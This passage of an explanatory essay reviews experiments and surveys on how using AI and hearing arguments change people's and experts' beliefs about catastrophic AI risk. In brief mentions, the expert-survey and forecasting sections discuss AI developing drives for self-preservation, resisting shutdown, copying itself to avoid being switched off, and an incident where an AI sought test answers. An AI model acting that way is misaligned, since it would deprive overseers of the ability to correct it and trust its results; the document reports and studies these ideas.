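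Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, took the first approach. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK through the polling company YouGov, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two articles on universal basic income were, and answer questions about a difficult text from a practice test for law school. Both groups then answered the same questions about AI.

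Haslberger and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT were neither more afraid of losing their jobs nor more negative about AI. They had predicted both effects before collecting any data, because political scientists have usually assumed that contact with a technology that can replace workers makes people feel less secure.

| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
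|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace me within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job to someone better with technology | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

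The first four differences are too large to attribute to chance, but their size is uncertain. For example, the true fall in the share who saw a threat to humanity could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. Neither of the last two differences is distinguishable from zero.

Beliefs may have moved in opposite directions among people with and without a university degree, which the averages would not show. The share who expected to lose their job to someone better with technology rose from about 6% to 14% among people without a degree and fell slightly among graduates. Only about a hundred people in each group had no degree, and this was one of many such comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

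People who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government training schemes and placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected AI to be good for themselves but disruptive for others. The researchers hadn't registered this explanation in advance, and their data can't confirm it.

### What half an hour can show

The experiment assigned ChatGPT use at random, so a selection effect can't explain the change. But it doesn't show that everyone would react the same way. Only about 16% of the 34,211 people YouGov asked in the spring of 2023 had a ChatGPT account, and people who had avoided AI out of fear weren't in the experiment. Two-thirds of the eventual participants were men. Few participants were enthusiasts, though. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% had an account but had never used it.

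Some participants may also have used ChatGPT to help answer the opinion questions. At the end, participants wrote a few sentences about how to deal with AI's effects on jobs, and the researchers judged that ChatGPT had probably written 37 of the answers in the group that was using it. Its help with the opinion questions would explain only part of the result. Even if ChatGPT had answered those questions for all 37 people and never agreed that AI was a threat, the share who agreed would have fallen by less than 4 points.

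Two other limits are more serious. The survey took a typical participant 28 minutes, with the opinion questions straight after the tasks. Participants weren't asked again a week later, so the effect may have worn off by then. "A serious threat to humanity" could also mean anything from fake news to extinction, so a person could stop agreeing that AI is one without changing their P(doom).

Three office tasks seem like poor evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe. ChatGPT would have edited the email equally well whether the risk of people losing control of its successors was high or low, so the experience should have barely changed a carefully formed estimate of catastrophic risk. However, some participants may have overestimated what AI could do in 2023 and corrected that belief. In their written answers, people who had used ChatGPT put slightly more emphasis on AI's current limitations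 and slightly less on job losses. If they thought the question was about the AI of 2023, it was reasonable for them to feel reassured.

ChatGPT had the opposite effect on Bengio, who became alarmed in the months after its release. He compared it with what he had expected AI to be able to do by then. Most participants in the experiment had no such forecast and probably noticed mainly that it was useful. The same product can therefore reassure one person and frighten another, depending on what they already know.

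AI products have also changed, from assistants that improve an email to agents that can finish an afternoon's programming while the user is out. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that in mid-2023 companies had not yet built tools like ChatGPT deeply into their work, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful.

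### An algorithm as the boss

Another experiment from 2023 gave people less pleasant contact with the technology. Researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked whether they supported using algorithms instead of officials for government decisions, such as who should get parole or food stamps. They then invited the workers to do one of two further jobs, rating comments for $3 or cataloguing short texts for $1.

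Three days later, the workers learned which job they had got. Some heard that an algorithm had assessed their suitability, and others heard that a staff member called Daniel or Danielle had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and both jobs involved the same work of reading eight expert comments and rating how positive they were.

In a separate part of the experiment, one group read seven favourable comments about AI and one critical one, another read seven critical comments and one favourable one, and a third read about the future of fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers again about algorithms in government. In total, 1,502 people completed all the stages.

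Having an algorithm for a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on using algorithms to hand out food stamps, even when it had turned them down for the better job. Their views didn't detectably change even though they were less satisfied with their assignment than other workers and put less effort into it. Most also knew about the algorithm. When asked later, 73% remembered that an algorithm had assigned their job, while only 10% of the other workers mistakenly thought one had assigned theirs.

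Reading the comments changed people's views slightly on average, but substantially on some questions. Support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 points higher among workers who had read mostly favourable comments about AI than among those who had read about fashion. Among those who had read mostly critical comments, it was 8 points lower than in the fashion group. The comments barely affected views on parole and restraining orders, where opposition to algorithms had been strongest from the start.

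The workers who had been sceptical about algorithms became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and supporters became less supportive after reading critical ones, so they weren't just picking out the comments they already agreed with. The researchers think this openness may not last, because in early 2023 Republicans and Democrats did not yet differ on the subject. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT.

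Experience can change beliefs about AI, as information can, and it changed the British participants' answers within half an hour. Experience probably changes a belief when it seems relevant to the question. People who work with ChatGPT see that AI can be useful, which bears on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks. They learn little about food stamps from losing a $3 job to an algorithm. The expert comments covered matters such as accuracy and racial discrimination, which apply much more directly to government decisions.

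The kind of contact might explain why the two experiments had different results. The British participants were in charge of the AI, whereas the American workers were subject to its decisions. The delay before the final survey doesn't explain the difference, because the algorithmic boss had no effect on opinions immediately after the task either. More and more people have both kinds of contact, using a chatbot at work and applying for jobs through software that screens them. A newer study by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, examines how people weigh personal encounters with AI against expert forecasts when forming views on social policy.

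### News and arguments

The effect of information depends on its content. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 US adults read three short articles in March and April 2024. One group read about the language skills of GPT models, an AI algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and AI chatbots that people date. The other group read about non-AI research on similar themes: how babies learn language from rhythm, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love.

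People trusted the AI advances less in every case. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation in medicine, three-quarters in language and one and a quarter in dating. In medicine, weaker excitement about the AI advance accounted for about half of the gap, and fear accounted for very little. Fear mattered more for the article about GPT. The pattern was the same regardless of how much people said they already knew, although hardly any called themselves experts.

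Nikolova and Angrisani compared trust in different inventions, not the same person's trust before and after reading, so these results don't show that reading about AI reduces trust in it. Someone who trusts research on brain chemistry more than a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend may have felt that way for years. The small gap in medicine suggests that people judge AI by what it is for, so a study of "AI use" could get different results depending on whether participants use it to check scans or for romance.

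Only one of the studies that surveyed people before and after contact with AI, or with ideas about it, measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collected estimates from 89 people at both the start and the end of an evening at Harvard. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They also agreed more strongly afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. The increase was about the same for people from universities as for everyone else.

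This is fairly weak evidence about the effect of hearing arguments, and it doesn't cover the effect of using AI. No comparison group spent the evening on something else. People chose broad bands, such as 40–60%, so the averages are approximate. People who have just listened to a discussion of extinction may also want their answers to show that they were paying attention.

Still, half an hour of using ChatGPT lowered one measure of perceived threat, while an evening of talk about AI risk raised another. People who work at AI companies get plenty of both kinds of immersion. If both effects are real, studies that mix the two could find more worry, less worry or no difference, depending on the mixture.

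### Before and after ChatGPT's release

In the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Danish researchers asked people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. They repeated the question in 2024 and also asked whether people had used ChatGPT. Of the 5,899 people who answered both times, 1,195 had tried it.

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, 62% of the people who would later use it already thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who wouldn't. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused this 27-point gap. The gap reflects a selection effect, in which people who already thought the benefits were greater were more likely to start using ChatGPT. Anyone relying on a single survey from 2024 could easily have missed this.

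Using ChatGPT also seems to have had some effect of its own, mainly on people without an opinion. In 2022, 37% of the sample were unsure whether AI in healthcare had more benefits than risks. By 2024, 29% of the unsure people who had tried ChatGPT had decided that it did, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and whether people had diabetes. Among people who already had a view in 2022, those who used ChatGPT did not become clearly more favourable or hostile, but they were less likely than non-users to become unsure.

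Undecided users may not have moved only towards approval. The main analysis weighted the sample to resemble the region's general population. Without those weights, undecided people who tried ChatGPT were more likely than those who didn't to end up seeing mainly benefits, but also more likely to end up seeing mainly risks. Using AI may therefore help people make up their minds without always pushing them in the same direction.

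Meanwhile, the sample as a whole grew more sceptical. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The trend was weaker among people who had used ChatGPT, but it appeared among both users and non-users, so something other than using it must have been changing people's minds. News coverage is an obvious candidate, though the researchers didn't measure it.

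This panel has a large sample and a baseline that nobody can now recreate, but it isn't an experiment. Curiosity or a more technical job could have led people both to try ChatGPT and to become more favorable toward AI. The sample was also unusual. The average age was over 60, about half of the participants had diabetes, and only 13% of those who had tried ChatGPT used it often. The question was about healthcare, the area where Nikolova and Angrisani found the least distrust of AI. If beliefs about catastrophe form in the same way, using AI should have the most effect on people who have thought little about the subject and little effect on those who have read several books about it.

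### After the first impression

Most of these studies measure first impressions, or something close to them. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students for longer. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students used it first in a lecture, then for ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After each stage, they reported whether their trust in Copilot had changed during that stage.

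| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

A drop in trust was more than twice as common after the project as after the lecture. Of the students whose trust had risen in the lecture, 40% then lost some of it. But slightly more students gained trust than lost it during the project, and average overall trust rose slightly each time, from 2.96 to 3.08 and then to 3.15 out of 5. Longer use therefore divided the students but didn't make the group as a whole distrustful.

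The students' reasons suggest they were responding to what they saw. After the project, 57% of those whose trust had risen mentioned correct code, and 54% of those whose trust had fallen mentioned incorrect code. Over a third of the students said Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. One student had given Copilot the entire program but still had to find the right file. A demonstration can easily miss such problems.

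The teaching may have contributed as much to the early rise in trust as using Copilot did. The lecturer spent about ten minutes explaining how language models produce their output and another fifteen showing what Copilot could do, while the students had only 13 minutes for their own first task. Every group both attended the lecture and tried Copilot, so the study can't separate the two effects. Trust in code is also very different from beliefs about AI risk.

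If the first hour of use is unrepresentative, the experiment with ChatGPT could have measured initial goodwill that later use would partly undo. There is little other evidence on this. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people had one counselling conversation that they knew was with an AI, and their general attitudes were almost unchanged afterwards. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, participants had friendly chats over five days, and their attitudes to chatbots also stayed largely stable. They could talk about whatever they liked, so some may have asked for advice while others vented, and different effects could have cancelled out.

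In the study with the longest assigned AI use, 89 Americans agreed in the summer of 2024 to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, about subjects such as stress and personal struggles. Another 60 carried on as normal. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* reports that when 114 of the 149 answered another survey a year later, the two groups did not differ detectably in their positive or negative attitudes to AI.

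That result is less informative than it sounds. Ten minutes a day for five weeks is under six hours, which a heavy user can reach in a day. The comparison group was also free to use AI. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded about half a standard deviation, and most effects in this field are smaller.

Attitudes did change over time in the two groups combined:

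| | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Negative attitudes rose slightly during the five-week experiment, and both positive and negative attitudes weakened only afterwards. If people had simply found AI reassuring, positive attitudes should have held steady or risen. The weakening of both looks more like people getting used to AI, which can happen whether or not it is safe. But the study had no comparison group of non-users, and the chatbots changed a great deal during that year. Participants' dependence on AI also stayed near the bottom of the scale, so they weren't heavily reliant on it.

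Using AI for months doesn't guarantee that people learn where it fails. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. By the third survey, all but one of the 23 participants used AI daily. They attempted a series of math problems, and fewer than half got the most complex one right. On that problem, the share who believed their answer was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who answered correctly. The samples were tiny, the participants changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show that AI made anyone overconfident. It does show that people who use AI every day can misjudge it on a problem with a definite answer, and whether AI will threaten human survival is much harder to check.

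### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have assigned people to use a current AI agent and then measured their beliefs about catastrophe. In the experiments on AI use described here, people used chatbots, a coding assistant or a simple hiring algorithm. Someone who gives an agent access to their files and leaves it to work for hours sees more competence than a chatbot shows in a few replies, and may also see the agent do something they never asked for. Either could change their beliefs about AI risk, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

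The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect of months of intensive use, which is what people usually mean when they say that heavy users know something others don't, or that they have lost perspective. The available evidence comes from surveys, and not all of it links heavy use to less worry. The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, argues from a survey of workers that for heavy users familiarity with AI "brings the matter home", making the threat to jobs seem more personal. That doesn't contradict the British experiment, in which people spent minutes on invented tasks. A translator who has watched AI take over her own work for a year has much better evidence about her job than someone who has used it to tidy up one email.

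A long experiment would be difficult but not impossible. Researchers can't stop a comparison group from using AI for six months, but they can offer half of a large sample a free subscription and some training, chosen at random, and then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose the offer raises the share of heavy users from 30% to 60%, and the share who think AI could cause human extinction ends up 3 points lower in the group that got it. If the offer affects beliefs only through heavy use, the effect on the people it turned into heavy users is

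3 points / (0.60 − 0.30) = 10 points.

Researchers would need roughly 4,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in a belief that about 40% of people hold. Haslberger and colleagues had about 500, which was enough only because the effect they found was so large.

Participants should also give a probability of catastrophe and say separately how worried they are, what they expect to happen to their jobs and how capable they think AI is. Without separate questions, someone who comes to think that AI is both more useful and more dangerous would seem not to have changed their mind. A follow-up survey some months after the subscription ends would show whether the changes in belief last.

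Even then, researchers could not tell from a fall in concern whether heavy use had informed people or made them complacent. To get closer to an answer, they could give everyone the same agent but send half of them a weekly list of its mistakes and the actions it had taken without permission. If concern fell equally in both groups, however long the list was, that would suggest people were responding to familiarity rather than to how the agent behaved.

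## Why AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk

People who build AI have worked with it for years, while experiments can expose participants to it for only minutes or weeks, yet even the people who build it disagree widely about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Both of them voiced their worries in 2023, but LeCun puts P(doom) below 1%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts it at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures and uses a survey of AI experts to look for the reasons.

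### How far researchers differ

Famous people may hold unusual views, so a large survey is a better guide to the field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to about 18,500 people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied. About half of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

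The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%, and the spread of the answers implies that a quarter of the researchers said roughly 20% or more. They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. For the sake of humanity's future, 35% wanted slower progress over the next five years, 38% wanted faster progress, and 27% wanted no change.

Most of the researchers surveyed were neither firmly optimistic nor firmly pessimistic. Although 68% thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

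Such a wide spread means that years of technical work don't lead people to one answer. Technical work could still affect their estimates, for example by raising everyone's by five points, which would leave them as far apart as before.

Researchers' estimates probably vary partly because the question is hard. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median answer was higher, at 10%, so the researchers can't all have been reporting a figure they had worked out beforehand.

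The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Only 15% replied, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the doomers' perspective. If others did the same, the survey overstates concern. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only vaguely in the invitation and offering $50, and they found no large bias when they checked. But researchers who objected to the questions could still decline after reading them.

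The survey is also out of date, since AI has advanced enormously in three years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, but the results were not yet available when the page was published. *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer panel of experts who answer questions repeatedly. On average, they gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. They gave 28% to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. One reader argues that this summary misreports the answers. Even if it is accurate, the 23% average could come from experts who all said about 23%, or from a quarter who were nearly certain of rapid progress and a majority who thought it almost impossible.

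### Experts and the public

If technical work made people generally fearful of AI, experts should be gloomier than everyone else. On most subjects they are far more cheerful. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, compares the shares of American adults and AI experts who expect AI to have a positive effect:

| Expect a positive effect on | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
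| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |

Experts were also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39% compared with 64%). The two groups had similar views only on elections and personal relationships.

Technical work may not have caused this optimism, because people who already think AI will do good have more reason to work on it. Experts can also be optimistic without dismissing the risk of catastrophe, as nearly half of the optimists in Grace and colleagues' survey were.

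### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field wanted to know what explains the experts' estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% responded, 111 experts in all. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

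Field took the most common objections to AI risk from 42 interviews with AI researchers and turned them into nine survey statements. The experts rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
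|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

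Field found that experts' answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could simply switch them off and that the risks were overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

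These clusters of beliefs don't divide the experts neatly into two groups of people. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention and still get too much of it.

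Field also asked the experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring more computers, whatever their final goals are. Many arguments for catastrophic risk depend on this idea because it explains why an AI would have a motive to resist people even if nobody designed it to be hostile.

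Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) More of them (47%) knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Just 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

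Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

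By contrast, the safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about some ordinary machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which model sets of variables that depend on their neighbours. The most concerned experts showed the same tendency. This counts against the claim that technical work produces concern about catastrophe. In Field's sample, concern was associated with having studied the arguments for it.

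### Learning, selection and recruitment

Field suggests that experts may be sceptical more because they are unfamiliar with safety research than because they disagree with it, but his results give some reason to doubt this. Most of the experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely to agree than academics. The two groups disagreed much more about whether existing methods can produce AGI and whether people can turn off a misbehaving AI. Explaining instrumental convergence to the sceptics would not resolve those disagreements.

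Selection could produce the same correlation even if no argument ever changed anyone's mind. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 machine-learning students already think the risk is high, and 30% of them go into AI safety, compared with 2% of the other 800. The safety field would have 60 worried members and 16 unworried ones, so 79% of it would be worried, compared with 15% of the students who did something else. Everyone in the field would then learn the term "instrumental convergence" as part of the job. A survey would show that people who know the term are much more worried, even though learning it didn't make them so.

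Selection continues after people enter the field. Safety researchers who stop believing in the risk have good reason to leave, while researchers who become alarmed about the systems they are building may quit or move to safety work. Both changes widen the gap in beliefs between the two professions. Selection also affects who reads about safety. An engineer who finds the first article silly is unlikely to read more, so their unfamiliarity with safety research may result from their disagreement.

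Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from one fellowship, which also funded the study, so they probably share reading lists as well as opinions. Every average in their column of the table is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Seven safety researchers can strongly affect the correlation in a sample this small. Suppose they averaged 3.5 for familiarity with instrumental convergence on Field's 0-to-4 scale, everyone else averaged 1.2, and the overall standard deviation was 1.3. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.15, well over half of the one Field found, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains.

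The test of knowledge was also one-sided, because all four safety terms come from writing by people who take the risk seriously. Someone who can define transubstantiation is more likely than average to be Catholic, but this is poor evidence that other people reject the doctrine out of ignorance. A fairer test would also check whether the worried experts knew the sceptics' best arguments.

In a much bigger sample, Grace and colleagues note a weaker version of the same pattern, in which researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, but Grace and colleagues did not recruit from a safety fellowship, so Field's recruitment method can't be the whole explanation. Learning and selection could both still contribute to the pattern. To separate them, a study would need to measure students' views before they chose a speciality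 and again several years later.

### Whether new arguments change minds

Field did run one experiment on learning, in which he randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts. Three were warnings about powerful technology: a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about technologies other than AI, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The experts rated the nine statements before and after reading.

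The experts' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence that arguments don't work on experts, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes reading. With groups that small, the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. Some of the experts' comments show why a short text might fail. One complained about predictions extrapolated from a graph and said that if such methods worked, he would have made a fortune on the stock market.

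An evening at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer result with a different kind of audience. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about the case for expecting extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. As already described, the average estimate of the 89 people who answered before and after rose by about 6 points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, also divides them by how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments:

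| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The less people knew about the subject, the more their views tended to shift during the evening. This makes sense whether or not the arguments are good, because people who have heard them many times have already reacted to them. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people.

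More surprisingly, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates on arrival as those who had read a little. If long exposure steadily raised people's estimates, those who had read the most should have started higher. But the audience had chosen to come, and the absence of unworried people, however much they had read, could hide a link that exists in the wider population.

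Two weaknesses of the study are that it had no comparison group and that one of the researchers was also the speaker. Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among those who had known little, but an hour of discussion can make newcomers more confident without making them more accurate.

### A contest between experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, gave experts much longer to persuade sceptics. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on these risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had predicted events up to about two years ahead with unusual accuracy. The institute paid people for persuading others as well as for good forecasts.

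The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

They thought this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they pointed out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were, as the bubble theory would predict, since people tend to judge common opinion by the people around them. However, someone can misjudge other people's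 opinions and still be right about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This makes it harder to attribute their concern about AI to immersion in the technology, since working with computers wouldn't obviously make someone more afraid of a virus. A general readiness to expect disaster would raise all three estimates, as would a habit of taking unprecedented events seriously.

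About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader of the announcement who quotes the full report. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The experts therefore differed from the superforecasters in their social circles as well as their expertise, and we can't tell from the gap between the two groups which difference mattered. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

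### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Some critics thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because the superforecasters never engaged deeply with the arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, helped choose the worried participants, who included AI safety researchers.

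The participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out, not because of anything a sceptic had said.

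Ignorance of the arguments does not explain this disagreement well. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case in much the same terms as its supporters used, although one reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the claim that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' views also barely changed after eighty hours of exposure to arguments about AI risk, far more than most machine-learning researchers have had. But the institute had recruited them because their estimates were still below 1% after the tournament, so the group was unlikely to include anyone whom four months of argument could persuade. The result is therefore weak evidence of how open-minded people in general would respond.

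The two sides agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. They disagreed mostly about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

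*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the collaboration, a small part of the gap was definitional. The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population wouldn't count. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think that this kind of takeover was more likely than extinction. But the groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group put the probability at 32%, and the other group put it at 1%.

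Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

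Part of the reason is that sceptics can't consistently expect to be persuaded. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics can still say what would persuade them, and they mostly wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group was willing to rely on theory. The Hugging Face breach in 2026 comes close to such a demonstration, although the AI was looking for test answers, not trying to copy itself. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether events like this have persuaded sceptics when the discussions could not.

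The disagreement about AI rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be just as dangerous to us. They also had more faith in arguments with several theoretical steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* objected that this faith may come from the position they were defending rather than a general taste for theory, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of who needs them.

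Social influence may matter too. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but conformity would produce the same result. If it is conformity, each group's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as discussed earlier, its members' views are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group were more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants personality tests, so these observations only suggest that the groups differed in personality.

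### How the forecasts have turned out

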